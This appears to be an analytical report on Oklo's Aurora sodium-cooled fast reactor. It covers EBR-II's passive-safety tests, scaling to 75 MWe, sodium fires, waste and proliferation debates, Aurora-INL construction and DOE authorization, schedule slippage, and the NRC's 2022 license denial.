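Metal expands when it gets hot. As the core heats up, its atoms move slightly farther apart, and more neutrons escape through the sides before they hit anything. With fewer neutrons left to cause fissions, power falls without any action by an operator. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Fades*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes this effect as the principle that EBR-II's engineers set out to prove.

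The sodium can also carry away decay heat without pumps. Hot sodium is lighter than cool sodium, so it rises out of the core while cooler sodium sinks to replace it. Oklo's *Passive Safety Infographic* (2026) lists this circulation as one of four layers of protection for the Aurora.

Chang and colleagues wrote the first effect as an equation. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from balance: above zero, power rises, and below zero, it falls. With the control rods held still,

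change in reactivity = A × (change in power) + B × (change in power ÷ flow) + C × (change in inlet temperature)

Power and flow are expressed as fractions of their normal values. A covers effects that depend on power alone, mainly fuel temperature. B covers the heating of sodium as it crosses the core, and C covers the temperature of the incoming sodium. All three are negative because higher temperatures reduce reactivity.

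If the pumps stop and power falls almost to zero, the fuel cools. This restores the reactivity in A, so the sodium has to run hotter to cancel it. Once net reactivity is back to zero, the sodium's temperature rise across the core is 1 + A/B times normal. Chang and colleagues put A/B for EBR-II between 0.1 and 0.25, so the normal rise of 102 °C would settle between 112 and 128 °C. If A were twice B, the rise would be three times normal, about 306 °C, and the sodium would leave the core at 677 °C.

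A is small in metal fuel because the fuel is never much hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel is far hotter in the middle, so it adds back more reactivity as it cools. This is the main reason Sackett considered a metal core, but not an oxide core, self-protecting when it loses cooling.

### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

EBR-II's operators tested this at full power on April 3, 1986, in front of an international audience of reactor engineers. In the first test, they cut the flow of coolant. Later that day, they restarted the reactor and blocked the removal of heat.

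| | Loss of coolant flow | Loss of heat removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the operators did | Cut power to the pumps in both sodium loops; the main pumps took about 95 seconds to stop | Stopped the second sodium loop, so that heat could not reach the steam generators |
| Emergency shutdown system | Low-flow signals bypassed; a special high-temperature trip stayed on | Normal trips stayed on but never acted |
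| Hottest sodium | About 700 °C, against a normal 477 °C and a boiling point of about 890 °C | No higher than normal |
| How it ended | Power fell to decay heat, and the core returned to near its normal average temperature | Power fell to decay heat, with inlet sodium about 45 °C above normal |

In the first test, which was the harder one, flow initially fell faster than power, so the core heated rapidly and its temperature peaked after about 90 seconds. The peak Sackett reported, 1,300 °F (about 700 °C), was almost 200 °C below the sodium's boiling point. The steel cladding around the fuel had a smaller margin. Planchon and colleagues predicted that, allowing for uncertainty, cladding in the hottest assembly could reach 802 °C, above EBR-II's normal limit of 715 °C for such events. They raised the limit for the test after heating fuel in furnaces and running one assembly hot in the reactor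 until it failed. The April test damaged no fuel.

The equation predicts the second result well. Raising EBR-II from zero to full power reduced its reactivity by about 30 cents. Physicists measure reactivity in dollars and cents, and at one dollar, power can rise too fast for control rods to stop it. To shut the reactor down, warmer inlet sodium had to remove the same 30 cents, and each degree removed about 0.7 cents. The predicted temperature rise is therefore 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43 °C, and the measured rise was 45 °C.

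An earlier test had shown that natural circulation could remove decay heat. On June 20, 1984, operators shut down EBR-II and turned off every sodium pump, including an auxiliary pump that a battery would normally have kept running in a blackout (Sumner and Wei, 2012, *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*). Temperatures rose briefly and then fell. But to limit decay heat, the operators had kept the reactor at full power for less than two hours beforehand. A commercial plant that has run for months would have more heat to remove.

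The 1986 results are strong evidence, partly because the engineers had predicted them. Before the final test, they ran 18 milder loss-of-flow tests, starting at 17 percent power, and checked their computer model against the measurements. But the conditions were favorable in two ways.

Engineers had modified the pump drives so that spinning generators kept the pumps turning, more and more slowly, for about 95 seconds after the power went off. When they extended the slowdown to 300 seconds in another test, the predicted peak cladding temperature dropped from 802 to 672 °C. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed an emergency shutdown to stay within its limits.

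The operators also kept the control rods still by switching off their motors. Planchon and colleagues had calculated that a rod moving out of the core during the loss-of-flow test could have overpowered the natural feedback. The 1986 tests therefore provide evidence about only two kinds of accident, both of them cooling failures.

### From 1.5 to 75 megawatts

Oklo's early Aurora designs differed from EBR-II. In 2016 the company began talks with the NRC about a version that would generate 1.5 MW of electricity. The version it applied to license in 2020 would have produced 4 MW of heat, according to NRC records, and used heat pipes instead of pumped sodium and a turbine driven by carbon dioxide instead of steam.

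A heat pipe is a sealed tube with a little liquid inside. The liquid boils at the hot end, the vapor condenses at the cool end, and the liquid flows back along a wick. It needs no pump, but each pipe can move only a limited amount of heat. A 200 MW reactor would need about 50 times as many pipes as a 4 MW one, all running into the core. Pumped sodium is easier to scale up, which is probably why Oklo switched. Some articles still describe the old design. Nuclear Engineering International's *Oklo advances licence application for Aurora powerhouse*, for example, covers Oklo's newer license plans but describes heat pipes and carbon dioxide.

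The NRC denied the application in January 2022, and Oklo then proposed larger designs. By 2023 it offered 15 and 50 MWe versions, and by 2025 it had raised the larger one to 75 MWe. The table shows how many units of each size the Ohio campus would need.

| Size of one unit | Units for Phase 1 (150 MW) | Units for the campus (1,200 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MWe | 100 | 800 |
| 15 MWe | 10 | 80 |
| 50 MWe | 3 | 24 |
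| 75 MWe | 150 ÷ 75 = 2 | 1,200 ÷ 75 = 16 |

The American Nuclear Society's *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) noted that Oklo's press releases had left out the Aurora's capacity. Oklo's *Company Overview* lists a 75 MWe reactor for Ohio and "up to 75 MWe" for Idaho. "Up to" allows for lower output, and if the first units delivered only 60 MWe each, Oklo would need 20 of them rather than 16 to reach 1.2 GW. Even at 75 MWe, 16 units leave no spare, so the campus would deliver its full 1.2 GW only when all of them were running at full power. But shutting one down to refuel would cut the campus's output by only about 6 percent, while a campus with a single large reactor would lose all of its output.

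Oklo may change the reactor's size again. In the 10-K, it mentioned possible versions of 100 MWe and higher. At 100 MWe, the campus would need only 12 units. Oklo is also planning a separate, smaller Aurora for an Air Force base in Alaska.

Size has a large effect on cost because a plant needs a control room, guards, operators and a license whether it generates 15 MW or 75 MW. Engineers often estimate that the cost of an industrial plant rises with its size to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a 75 MWe Aurora would cost 5^0.6 ≈ 2.6 times as much as a 15 MWe one and generate five times as much power, so each kilowatt would cost a little over half as much. The rule comes from ordinary industrial plants and is only a rough guide to reactors. Oklo also hopes to save money by building parts in factories and getting better with repetition, but larger units would give the factories much less practice,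 since a 1.2 GW campus needs only 16 units at 75 MWe, compared with 80 at 15 MWe.

### What still applies at 75 megawatts

Very little of the safety case in Oklo's *Part II* (2020) applies to a 75 MWe Aurora. That case relied on the earlier reactor's small size, low power, low decay heat and small amount of fuel. The 4 MW reactor would have had to shed about a quarter of a megawatt of heat just after shutdown. A 75 MWe Aurora would have to shed about 50 times as much.

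EBR-II is a better guide to the new design than Oklo's own earlier reactor, but it differs in several ways.

| | EBR-II | Current Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 62.5 MW | About 200 MW |
| Electricity | About 20 MWe | Up to 75 MWe |
| Uranium-235 in fuel | 63 percent | Under 20 percent |
| Normal outlet temperature | 473 °C | 500 °C |

The first difference weakens the effect that shuts the reactor down. A core produces neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface. If Oklo built a core with the same shape and power density as EBR-II's, it would have 3.2 times the volume and be 3.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.5 times as wide, with about a third less surface per unit of volume. A smaller share of the neutrons would escape, so expansion would do less to slow the chain reaction. Having less surface relative to volume also makes it harder to remove decay heat through the wall of the reactor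 tank.

Because of its lower enrichment, an Aurora would probably settle at a higher temperature than EBR-II after losing its pumps. Its fuel would have much more uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which is called the Doppler effect. This slows the chain reaction when the fuel overheats, but uranium-238 absorbs fewer neutrons as the fuel cools, which adds to A in the equation and would probably make A/B higher than in EBR-II.

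Planchon and colleagues wrote that the favorable balance of feedbacks was typical of metal-fueled reactors "of all sizes," because it comes mainly from how well metal conducts heat, and they cited calculations for larger commercial plants. A metal-fueled Aurora would probably behave more like EBR-II than like an oxide-fueled reactor. But nobody has run the full-power tests on a metal-fueled plant as large as an Aurora, and how much margin an Aurora keeps depends on the details of its core.

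Oklo could measure this directly. Before the 1986 tests, EBR-II's operators changed the coolant flow by up to 30 percent and, separately, the inlet temperature, and observed how power responded. These mild tests predicted the results of the severe ones well, and Planchon and colleagues recommended the same approach for new plants. Aurora-INL, with its extra test equipment, would be well suited to these tests.

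Another open question is how a 75 MWe Aurora's pumps would keep enough sodium moving in the first minute or two after a blackout, which takes heavy spinning parts or some other store of energy. Oklo also has to show what happens if a control rod moves out by mistake. EBR-II's metal fuel gives some reassurance. Sackett wrote that in a separate test reactor, metal pins typically survived up to about four times their normal power, compared with about three times for oxide.

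In April, NRC staff completed their evaluation of Oklo's *Principal Design Criteria for the Aurora Powerhouse* (2026) and have approved the general requirements it sets for the design. Oklo still has to prove that the design meets them.

If the safety argument is right, the reactor can shut itself down and needs fewer backup systems, which should save money. Sackett called cost "the major issue" for fast reactors and saw this as the best chance of reducing it.

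### Leaks, fires and the record of fast reactors

The best-known sodium fire happened at Monju, a 280 MWe reactor in Japan. In December 1995, a temperature sensor broke in the secondary sodium loop, and several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked and burned. The fire released no significant radiation and hurt no one, but the operator hid video of the damage, and the reactor stayed shut for more than 14 years. It ran again briefly in 2010, and the government decided in 2016 to close it permanently.

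EBR-II had a major sodium leak and fire early in its life. Sackett wrote that staff put the fire out and that sodium leaks injured no one in 30 years. The steam generators, where sodium and water are closest, never leaked. Their tubes had double walls, and both walls would have had to fail before sodium met water. This record would be relevant to an Aurora's steam generators only if Oklo built them to the same standard.

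Sackett worked at EBR-II for much of its life and has an obvious interest in its reputation. But the evidence from both plants suggests that a sodium fire outside the reactor is unlikely to cause a nuclear disaster, though it can close a plant for years. Such a fire is therefore a greater concern for Oklo's investors than for Pike County's residents.

Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, had a different kind of accident. Its builders had added zirconium plates below the core to spread out any molten fuel. Two plates broke loose, and one blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, according to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013). Both assemblies partly melted on October 5, 1966. Workers had seen unusually high temperatures that June and August and had moved fuel around in response. They repaired the reactor and restarted it several years later.

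Passive safety would not reliably prevent an accident like this. The core shuts itself down when it heats up as a whole, but a blockage may melt one or two assemblies while the rest stay at normal temperature. Protection has to come from fuel assemblies with several separate sodium inlets, good sensors, and operators who shut the reactor down when readings look wrong.

An even earlier accident showed that heat can raise a fast reactor's power instead of lowering it. In 1955, EBR-I, EBR-II's predecessor, partly melted during a test with some of its automatic shutdowns disabled. Its fuel rods had bent inward as they heated, which brought the fuel closer together and raised the power. Touran (2022) wrote that the experiments at EBR-I led to fundamental changes in how designers hold a fast core in place. A small effect remained at EBR-II, where Chang and colleagues allowed for bending to add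 up to 2.5 cents of reactivity, while all other effects together removed 30 cents. Oklo also has to control fuel bending in its own core.

Fast reactors have a mixed operating record. France's Superphénix, the largest ever built, spent much of its short life shut down. Russia's BN-600 has generated power since 1980 with a respectable capacity factor, despite more than two dozen sodium leaks in its first two decades. EBR-II's capacity factor approached 80 percent while running experiments, according to Sackett. That is good for a test reactor, but about ten percentage points below the 90 percent on which the campus's energy figures are based.

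Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has been a persistent critic of reactors like the Aurora. In *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021), he argued that sodium-cooled fast reactors are not clearly safer than the water-cooled plants they would replace, because sodium burns and a fast core could become more reactive in a severe accident and release energy violently. He also argued that the claimed uranium savings mostly disappear without fuel recycling.

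The laboratories cite EBR-II in response to the first point. Sackett wrote that a risk assessment put EBR-II's risks at about a tenth of those of a typical water-cooled plant, and that they would have been lower if the plant had been more resistant to earthquakes. Lyman's worst case requires the sodium to boil or the fuel to melt and collect, and the 1986 tests give good reason to think that a metal core would avoid both after an ordinary loss of cooling. Lyman's argument is stronger for accidents the tests didn't cover, such as blockages and rod failures, where the evidence comes from analysis and small experiments. On uranium, Lyman is right about the Ohio plants as long as they run on fresh HALEU.

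### Waste, recycling and proliferation

*Nuclear waste from small modular reactors* (Krall, Macfarlane and Ewing, 2022) compared the waste from three small reactors with that from a conventional 1,100 MWe plant, for the same amount of energy. The three designs came from Toshiba, NuScale and Terrestrial Energy, according to Stanford University (2022). Toshiba's was a sodium-cooled fast reactor of about 10 MWe. The study found that small reactors would increase the volume of waste by a factor of 2 to 30. News coverage, such as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Mini Nuclear Reactors Have an Outsized Waste Problem*, led with this range. The factor of 30 applies to long-lived waste such as irradiated steel. The largest increase for spent fuel was a factor of 5.5.

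The cause is neutron leakage, which also makes a small core safer. Escaping neutrons make the surrounding steel radioactive instead of splitting uranium. Krall and colleagues also expected the spent fuel of small reactors to contain relatively high concentrations of material that can still sustain a chain reaction, so it would need more careful handling and storage. Fuel with sodium inside its cladding also reacts with water, so it needs treatment before burial.

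NuScale objected that the study had used figures for an older, less powerful version of its reactor. Scientists at the Argonne and Idaho laboratories then compared three designs closer to construction and found much smaller differences from conventional plants. One was TerraPower's 345 MWe sodium-cooled reactor. The scientists expected it to produce less spent fuel by weight than a water-cooled plant generating the same amount of electricity, because its fuel stays in the reactor longer and yields more energy.

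The two sides mostly disagree about which designs represent small reactors. At 75 MWe, the Aurora falls between Toshiba's reactor and TerraPower's in size, so neither result applies directly. It should leak a smaller share of its neutrons than Toshiba's. The amount of spent fuel will depend mainly on how much energy Oklo gets from each kilogram before replacing it, and results from EBR-II are encouraging. After early failures, its engineers left more room for the metal fuel to swell, and more than 20 percent of the heavy atoms in some later fuel were split, compared with about 5 percent in ordinary reactor fuel.

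The sodium becomes waste when a plant closes. Workers at a purpose-built facility turned EBR-II's 89,000 gallons into solid sodium hydroxide for landfill. They treated the sodium left in the tank with damp carbon dioxide, which can take several years. Oklo would eventually have to treat the sodium from 16 reactors.

Oklo plans to deal with its waste mainly by recycling spent fuel through pyroprocessing, a method that Argonne National Laboratory developed with the fuel of EBR-II, the reactor it designed and ran. Workers chop up the spent fuel and dissolve it in molten salt at 500 °C. An electric current then collects uranium on one electrode and a mixture of uranium, plutonium and other heavy elements on another. According to Sackett, most of what remains decays within hundreds of years instead of many thousands, because the long-lived heavy elements go back into a reactor.

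Pyroprocessing also raises concerns about nuclear weapons because it recovers plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Sackett considered the process resistant to proliferation because it is "virtually impossible to cleanly separate" the plutonium from the elements that come with it. Lyman and other critics reply that a country could purify the mixture with a further chemical step, and that the mixture is much easier to steal or divert than intact spent fuel. A 2009 review by scientists at several US national laboratories found pyroprocessing only modestly more resistant to proliferation than older reprocessing methods. The critics have the stronger argument, though the risk is greater if other countries copy the technology than at a guarded plant in Tennessee.

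Fresh fuel is a smaller concern, but in a 2024 *Science* article, Lyman and four other researchers argued that a metric ton or less of HALEU enriched to near the 20 percent limit might be enough for a crude bomb without further enrichment. The government has awarded Oklo five tons for Aurora-INL alone, and a 16-unit campus would handle many times that. Other experts doubt that such a bomb would be practical, but the amounts are large enough to justify tighter security than ordinary reactor fuel gets.

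The Ohio reactors can run without fuel recycling. Oklo aims to have a commercial recycling plant by the early 2030s. Until one opens or the government builds a permanent repository, the reactors' spent fuel will probably stay in storage in Pike County.

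## The first Aurora, under construction in Idaho

Oklo has started building one Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory, where EBR-II ran for 30 years. Aurora-INL provides the only direct evidence of how the company builds this reactor, and that evidence is still limited. On its August 2026 earnings call, Oklo reported that crews were still moving onto the site and that excavation for the reactor area was "near completion."

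The project began long before excavation. DOE gave Oklo a site use permit in December 2019, which let it plan a plant on laboratory land but didn't approve a reactor. Oklo also won access to fuel recovered from EBR-II through a competition that DOE launched in 2019. The Aurora was then a 1.5 MWe design. Oklo has kept the site and the fuel through a license denial and a fifty-fold increase in the reactor's planned output.

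In summer 2025, Oklo chose a subsidiary of the construction company Kiewit as lead constructor. Kiewit says the contract covers construction and support for design and procurement. Oklo held the groundbreaking ceremony on September 22, 2025.

Some of the equipment is further along than the site. *In a First for Advanced Nuclear* (Patel, 2026) reported that Oklo has a binding contract with Siemens Energy for an SST-600 steam turbine and its generator, and that both were in production in Germany by June 2026. The turbine is a standard industrial model, so it carries less risk than the reactor vessel, sodium pumps and steam generators. In the second quarter of 2026, Oklo bought two companies that should help with these riskier parts. ARMEC is a manufacturer that now works on components for Aurora-INL, and Creative Engineers has about 30 years of experience with sodium and similar metals.

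### The five steps of DOE authorization

Like Groves, Aurora-INL is going through DOE's Reactor Pilot Program. DOE picked 11 projects for the program in August 2025. Oklo (2025) counted three of them as its own: Aurora-INL; the isotope reactor that became Groves; and Pluto, a reactor for testing fuel and components.

Each project has to pass the same five steps.

| Step | What the developer has to show | Aurora-INL |
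|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Design Agreement | Which safety standards the design will meet, and how the developer will demonstrate that it meets them | Approved March 2026 |
| Preliminary Documented Safety Analysis | What could go wrong, how bad it would be, and which controls the design will include | Approved June 2026 |
| Documented Safety Analysis | That the final design is safe, with the limits operators must observe | Not yet approved |
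| Readiness review | That the finished plant, its staff and its procedures are ready for nuclear fuel | To come |
| Startup authorization | That nothing remains to prevent fuel loading and startup tests | To come |

The second approval is the most important so far. It covers the preliminary analysis, which contains the hazard and accident analyses, the safety controls and Oklo's design commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). Oklo can now finish the design and continue building on a basis that DOE has accepted. But the design was unfinished when DOE approved the analysis, so Oklo still has to show that the actual pumps, control rods and fuel will perform as assumed in the analysis. It expects to complete the third step only when the plant is close to commercial operation. If DOE finds a problem then, Oklo may have to change equipment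 it has already installed.

The last stage, from permission to start up to permission to run without restrictions, took almost four months for Groves, a low-power reactor. DOE authorized startup in July 2026, after a readiness review, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). Groves reached criticality in early August, but DOE kept a final hold on operations until November. Aurora-INL will also have to raise its power in stages, bring its sodium loops up to temperature and test a turbine.

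### Why Oklo left the NRC's route for this plant

Oklo had been preparing to license Aurora-INL with the NRC. Shortly before DOE announced its selections, NRC staff checked a draft of the first part of Oklo's license application and found no gaps that would stop them from accepting it for review, according to Oklo (2025).

Oklo switched mainly to save time. A company seeking a combined license generally can't build the safety-related parts of a plant until the NRC issues the license. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for reviewing new reactors. If Oklo had applied at the end of 2025 and the NRC had used the full 18 months, the license would have arrived in mid-2027, within a year of when Oklo wanted the plant running. Under DOE's process, Oklo can build while the review continues.

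Fuel was another reason to take the DOE route. On its November 2025 call, Oklo (2025) said this route would speed up fuel preparation as well as construction. The fuel is government material, and Oklo plans to fabricate it at the same laboratory, so DOE can oversee both the fuel plant and the reactor.

DOE's process is faster, but its authority covers only reactors for research, development and demonstration. Oklo is therefore still pursuing an NRC license for Aurora-INL's later commercial operation, and may have to satisfy both agencies about the same plant. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from DOE projects, which should reduce the repetition.

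DOE's approval is also weaker evidence of safety than the NRC's would be. DOE wants the pilot program to succeed, and the executive orders behind it called for three reactors to reach criticality by July 4, 2026. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But DOE and its predecessors have overseen reactors in Idaho for decades, including EBR-II, and DOE probably knows as much about sodium cooling as anyone in the country.

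### A record of later dates

Oklo has been giving start dates for its first Aurora since it was a much smaller machine.

| When Oklo gave the date | Aurora design at the time | Target for first operation | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.5 MWe | Early to mid-2020s | First license application |
| 2023 | 15 or 50 MWe | 2026 or 2027 | License denied in 2022; larger design |
| November 2024 | 15 or 50 MWe | Late 2027 | Oklo dropped the earlier part of its range |
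| Summer 2025 | 75 MWe | Late 2027 to early 2028 | Larger design again; Kiewit hired |
| November 2025 | 75 MWe | 2027 to 2028 | Move to DOE authorization |
| 2026 | Up to 75 MWe | 2028 | 2027 no longer part of the target |

The license denial and the new design explain the first delay. The later changes are smaller, and Oklo has tended to give a new target date without calling it a delay. In November 2024, for example, Oklo (2024) described the plant as "on track" for late 2027, although a year earlier it had given 2026 as a possible date.

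Switching to DOE review didn't bring the plant's target date forward. Oklo gave almost the same date range before and after the switch, and has since dropped the earlier half. The faster review may have offset delays elsewhere, or the review may not have been what was holding the plant back.

Fuel is one likely reason that 2027 is no longer realistic. Oklo can't make the first core until it has installed and started up the equipment in its Idaho fuel plant, which it expects to do during 2027. Construction time is another likely reason. In August 2026, when excavation was nearly finished, Oklo had 17 to 28 months left to complete the plant and start it up in 2028. EBR-II took about six years from the start of construction to its first electricity in 1964. Oklo can use that experience, buy a standard turbine and build more of the plant in factories, but its reactor has to produce three times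 as much heat as EBR-II.

In mid-2023, the middle of Oklo's target range for starting Aurora-INL was the end of 2026. The target is now mid-2028, so it has slipped by a year and a half in about three and a half years, or roughly five months per year. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the reactor will start in the autumn of 2029. This estimate is crude, and a project with a contractor and an approved preliminary safety analysis might slip less than one that existed mostly on paper. But large construction projects also run into new delays once digging starts, so 2029 seems to me more likely than 2028.

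### The missing price

Oklo hasn't given a total cost for Aurora-INL. In August, Oklo (2026) told analysts it would provide an update by the end of the year, after further work with Kiewit.

At the cost per kilowatt that Oklo told investors to expect in 2023, a 75 MWe plant would cost about $350 million. At the illustrative $10,000 per kilowatt used above for Ohio, which draws on other reactor projects, it would cost $750 million. A figure near $350 million would be very good news for the Ohio campus, though it would still be an estimate for a plant barely above ground.

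Which costs Oklo counts will also matter. On its August call, Oklo said it was recording some first-of-a-kind costs as operating expenses, which helped raise its forecast of the cash its operations would use in 2026. A total that included only capital spending would leave these costs out. Oklo also raised its capital budget for the year, partly because it was ordering the Aurora-INL equipment that takes longest to make and starting work on the plant's grid connection earlier than planned. It said the early work was meant to protect the schedule and that it hadn't brought the start date forward.

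### What Groves adds

Oklo broke ground on Groves and Aurora-INL within weeks of each other. Eleven months later, Groves was a working reactor, while Aurora-INL was still at the excavation stage.

Oklo built Groves quickly, finishing most of the construction in 229 days on open land in Texas that had no existing nuclear facilities. It paid for the project itself and either made the main components or bought them commercially. A company that managed projects badly would probably have taken months longer.

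Some of this experience should carry over to Idaho. Oklo now has staff who have taken a reactor through a DOE readiness review, and it knows what paperwork the department expects. World Nuclear News reports that Oklo plans to use Groves to train people for later plants and to test the drives that move control rods in and out of the core.

But other projects in the pilot program also moved fast. Groves was the fifth of the program's reactors to reach criticality (Patel, 2026, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*), though it was the first on private land. All five started up within about a year of their selection, so much of the credit has to go to the program and to the modest size of the projects.

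Groves was also an easier kind of reactor to build than an Aurora. It makes little heat, which the pool around it can absorb, and its operators can see into the core. To build an Aurora, Oklo has to weld large steel vessels and pipes that will hold hot sodium for decades, and keep air and water away from the sodium. Building Groves gave Oklo no practice at this. It also didn't test Oklo's ability to make Aurora-INL's first core, which has to come from a fuel plant that Oklo is still equipping.

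Even the management lessons from Groves have limits, because many firms can run a project well and still lose control of one ten times the size. Groves cost about $75 million including fuel, a tenth of what one Aurora would cost at $10,000 per kilowatt. Oklo also led the Groves project itself, while Kiewit is the lead constructor in Idaho, with a much larger workforce and many more suppliers to coordinate.

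### What a working Aurora-INL would settle for Ohio

Oklo would answer most of the physics questions in the first months of operation if it repeated the mild feedback tests that EBR-II's operators ran. Oklo said in August that dynamic feedback tests had matched its models, with a quick and stable response. That is encouraging, but tests on the complete reactor would be far more convincing because they would include its real pumps, heat exchangers and control rods.

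A finished plant would also give Oklo a construction cost and build time that lenders could check. If Aurora-INL cost $600 million and took three years, a bank could start from those numbers when assessing Phase 1. Kiewit is also helping to plan Phase 1 under a memorandum of understanding, so some of the people who learn from mistakes in Idaho could apply those lessons in Ohio.

Reliability would take longer to establish. A reactor can pass all its startup tests and break down soon afterward. Monju's sodium pipe leaked little more than three months after the reactor was connected to the grid. Oklo would need several years of operation, including refueling, to show that an Aurora can run 90 percent of the time. Oklo also can't learn from one plant how much cheaper the sixteenth would be.

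Even if Aurora-INL ran perfectly, the NRC would still have to license the Ohio units at their own site, with its own soil, flood risk and neighbors. Good results from a core made of recovered EBR-II fuel also would not show that Oklo could get enough newly enriched HALEU for Ohio.

The schedule limits how much Oklo can learn from Aurora-INL in time for the Ohio campus. If the reactor starts up at the end of 2028, Oklo will have little more than a year of operating data by the earliest date for Phase 1. It will have to order the main components for Ohio, and probably pour the concrete, before it has any operating data.

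## The 2022 license denial and the licenses Ohio needs

Oklo has applied for a reactor license once, on March 11, 2020, when it asked the NRC for a combined license to build and run one Aurora reactor of about 1.5 MWe at Idaho National Laboratory. It was the first privately funded application for a commercial advanced reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo submits first advanced reactor licence application*. The NRC denied it on January 6, 2022, without starting the full safety review.

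The reactor in the application denied in 2022 would have used heat pipes and produced a fiftieth of the output planned for each Ohio unit, so the denial is weak evidence about whether the current design is safe. It is better evidence of what the NRC wants from an applicant and how Oklo responded when the agency asked for more information.

### What Oklo left out in 2020

Andrea Veil, who ran the NRC's reactor office, gave the reasons in the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), a letter to DeWitte. Oklo's application had so many gaps that Veil's staff could not work out a schedule for reviewing it. The NRC normally declines to docket, or formally accept for review, such an application and gives the company up to about six months to fill the gaps. In June 2020 the staff instead docketed Oklo's application under a two-step process they devised for the company.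 They allowed five months for Step 1, in which Oklo would settle four basic questions, but Oklo never completed it. The detailed review would have followed in Step 2, and the staff had hoped to finish both steps within the NRC's standard 36 months.

Two of the four questions were still open at the end. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident that designers have to assume could happen. It determines much about the plant, including the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the area that needs an emergency plan. If Oklo left a blocked fuel assembly off its list of credible accidents, for example, it would not have to design the plant to survive one, even though a blockage melted fuel at Fermi 1. Oklo used its own new method to draw up the list and choose the worst case, but the NRC wrote that the company had not given enough technical detail to explain its result.

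The other open question was safety classification. A pump, valve or sensor is safety-related if the plant depends on it in an accident to control the chain reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. Safety-related parts cost much more because they have to meet stricter standards for design, manufacture and testing. Oklo asserted that its reactor needed none. The reactor's low decay heat made this more plausible, but it was still a very strong claim that would also have saved Oklo a lot of money, and the staff wanted to see the analysis behind it.

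The NRC staff asked Oklo for more information several times. Oklo answered written questions in October 2020, but the staff replied in November that they still could not define the scope of a full review. In December Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review. In July 2021 it submitted two reports on its methods, and the staff listed eight areas where they needed more information. After three public meetings that September, Oklo sent revised reports, but the staff found "no new substantive information" in them.

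Veil's letter is one side's account, and some of the delay may have come from the NRC's inexperience with this kind of reactor. But the letter cites a dated document for nearly every exchange, and it is hard to blame the agency for Oklo's choice of method. Before applying, Oklo had taken part in a trial of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyze and classifying equipment, but it based its application on a different method of its own. The NRC endorsed the industry method in June 2020.

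The NRC denied the application "without prejudice," so Oklo can apply again with the missing information. The agency made no finding about the safety of the design. Any new application has to pass a completeness check, and the NRC warned that it would not docket an incomplete one. Oklo probably can't count on a second two-step process.

In a statement published in POWER Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022), Oklo said it was "eager to continue moving forward." It did not resubmit the 1.5 MWe design. That September it sent the NRC a plan for future licensing work, according to ANS's *Oklo provides updates on DOE, NRC approvals*. Over the next year it filed papers on safety classification and the events that can start an accident, which were close to the two subjects on which its application had failed.

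### What Oklo has filed for Ohio

As of early December 2026, Oklo does not appear to have filed a license application, a notice of intent or a site report for Pike County, though the evidence is indirect. The NRC's *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse* page lists 16 filings and meetings, none with Ohio in the title, but the agency last updated the page on December 10, 2025, a month before the Meta announcement. The NRC's separate *Aurora* page covers only the application the agency denied.

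Later accounts also suggest that Oklo had not applied for a combined license. In June 2026, *Oklo Inc. (NYSE: OKLO) Pursues Flexible Licensing Path* (Scott, 2026) described the Ohio project as advancing toward the combined license application stage. AlphaSense's summary of the November earnings call lists progress on site development, fuel procurement and grid interconnection, but no NRC filing.

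An application would be hard to miss, since the NRC publishes them and Oklo would want investors to know, but a short letter telling the agency to expect one could more easily have gone unnoticed.

### What the NRC has checked so far

In 2025, the NRC did a readiness assessment of a draft of the first phase of Oklo's application for Aurora-INL in Idaho. The assessment helps the Ohio project less than it helps Aurora-INL. The first phase covered siting and the environment, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and these parts depend most on location, so Oklo will have to rewrite most of them for Pike County. A readiness assessment also doesn't approve anything. Staff check whether the material looks complete enough to review, and judge whether it is correct later. The second phase should contain the safety analysis, the part that failed in 2020. The NRC was still auditing material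 for that phase in December 2025.

The approved report on principal design criteria is more useful, because Oklo can cite it for an Aurora at any site. The criteria are the basic requirements the design must meet, such as being able to shut down, detect sodium leaks and remove decay heat. Oklo submitted them in August 2025, and the NRC approved a revised version on April 22, 2026, eight and a half months later.

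In their evaluation, which Oklo published with the criteria, NRC staff checked whether Oklo had chosen suitable requirements. They did not examine in detail how the Aurora would meet them, and used Oklo's description of the reactor only as background. Anyone who cites the report has to propose a substantially similar design or explain why the differences don't matter.

Oklo started with the NRC's guidance for sodium-cooled reactors, then removed or replaced several groups of criteria. The NRC staff agreed to the changes on the condition that Oklo prove certain things later.

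| What Oklo removed or replaced | Its reason | What it still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for electric power systems | The Aurora does not need electricity to stay safe in an accident | No important safety function uses electric power, possibly including emergency lighting, communications and monitoring after an accident |
| A conventional containment structure | The sodium is near atmospheric pressure, so a set of barriers can hold in radioactive material | How well the barriers have to perform, and why that is enough |
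| Criteria for the second sodium loop | A failure there would have no significant impact on the plant | The loop has no important safety function, for example because the plant can withstand a burst steam generator tube |
| Criteria for separate equipment cooling | Air flowing past the reactor vessel provides all the cooling needed | No important equipment needs any other cooling |

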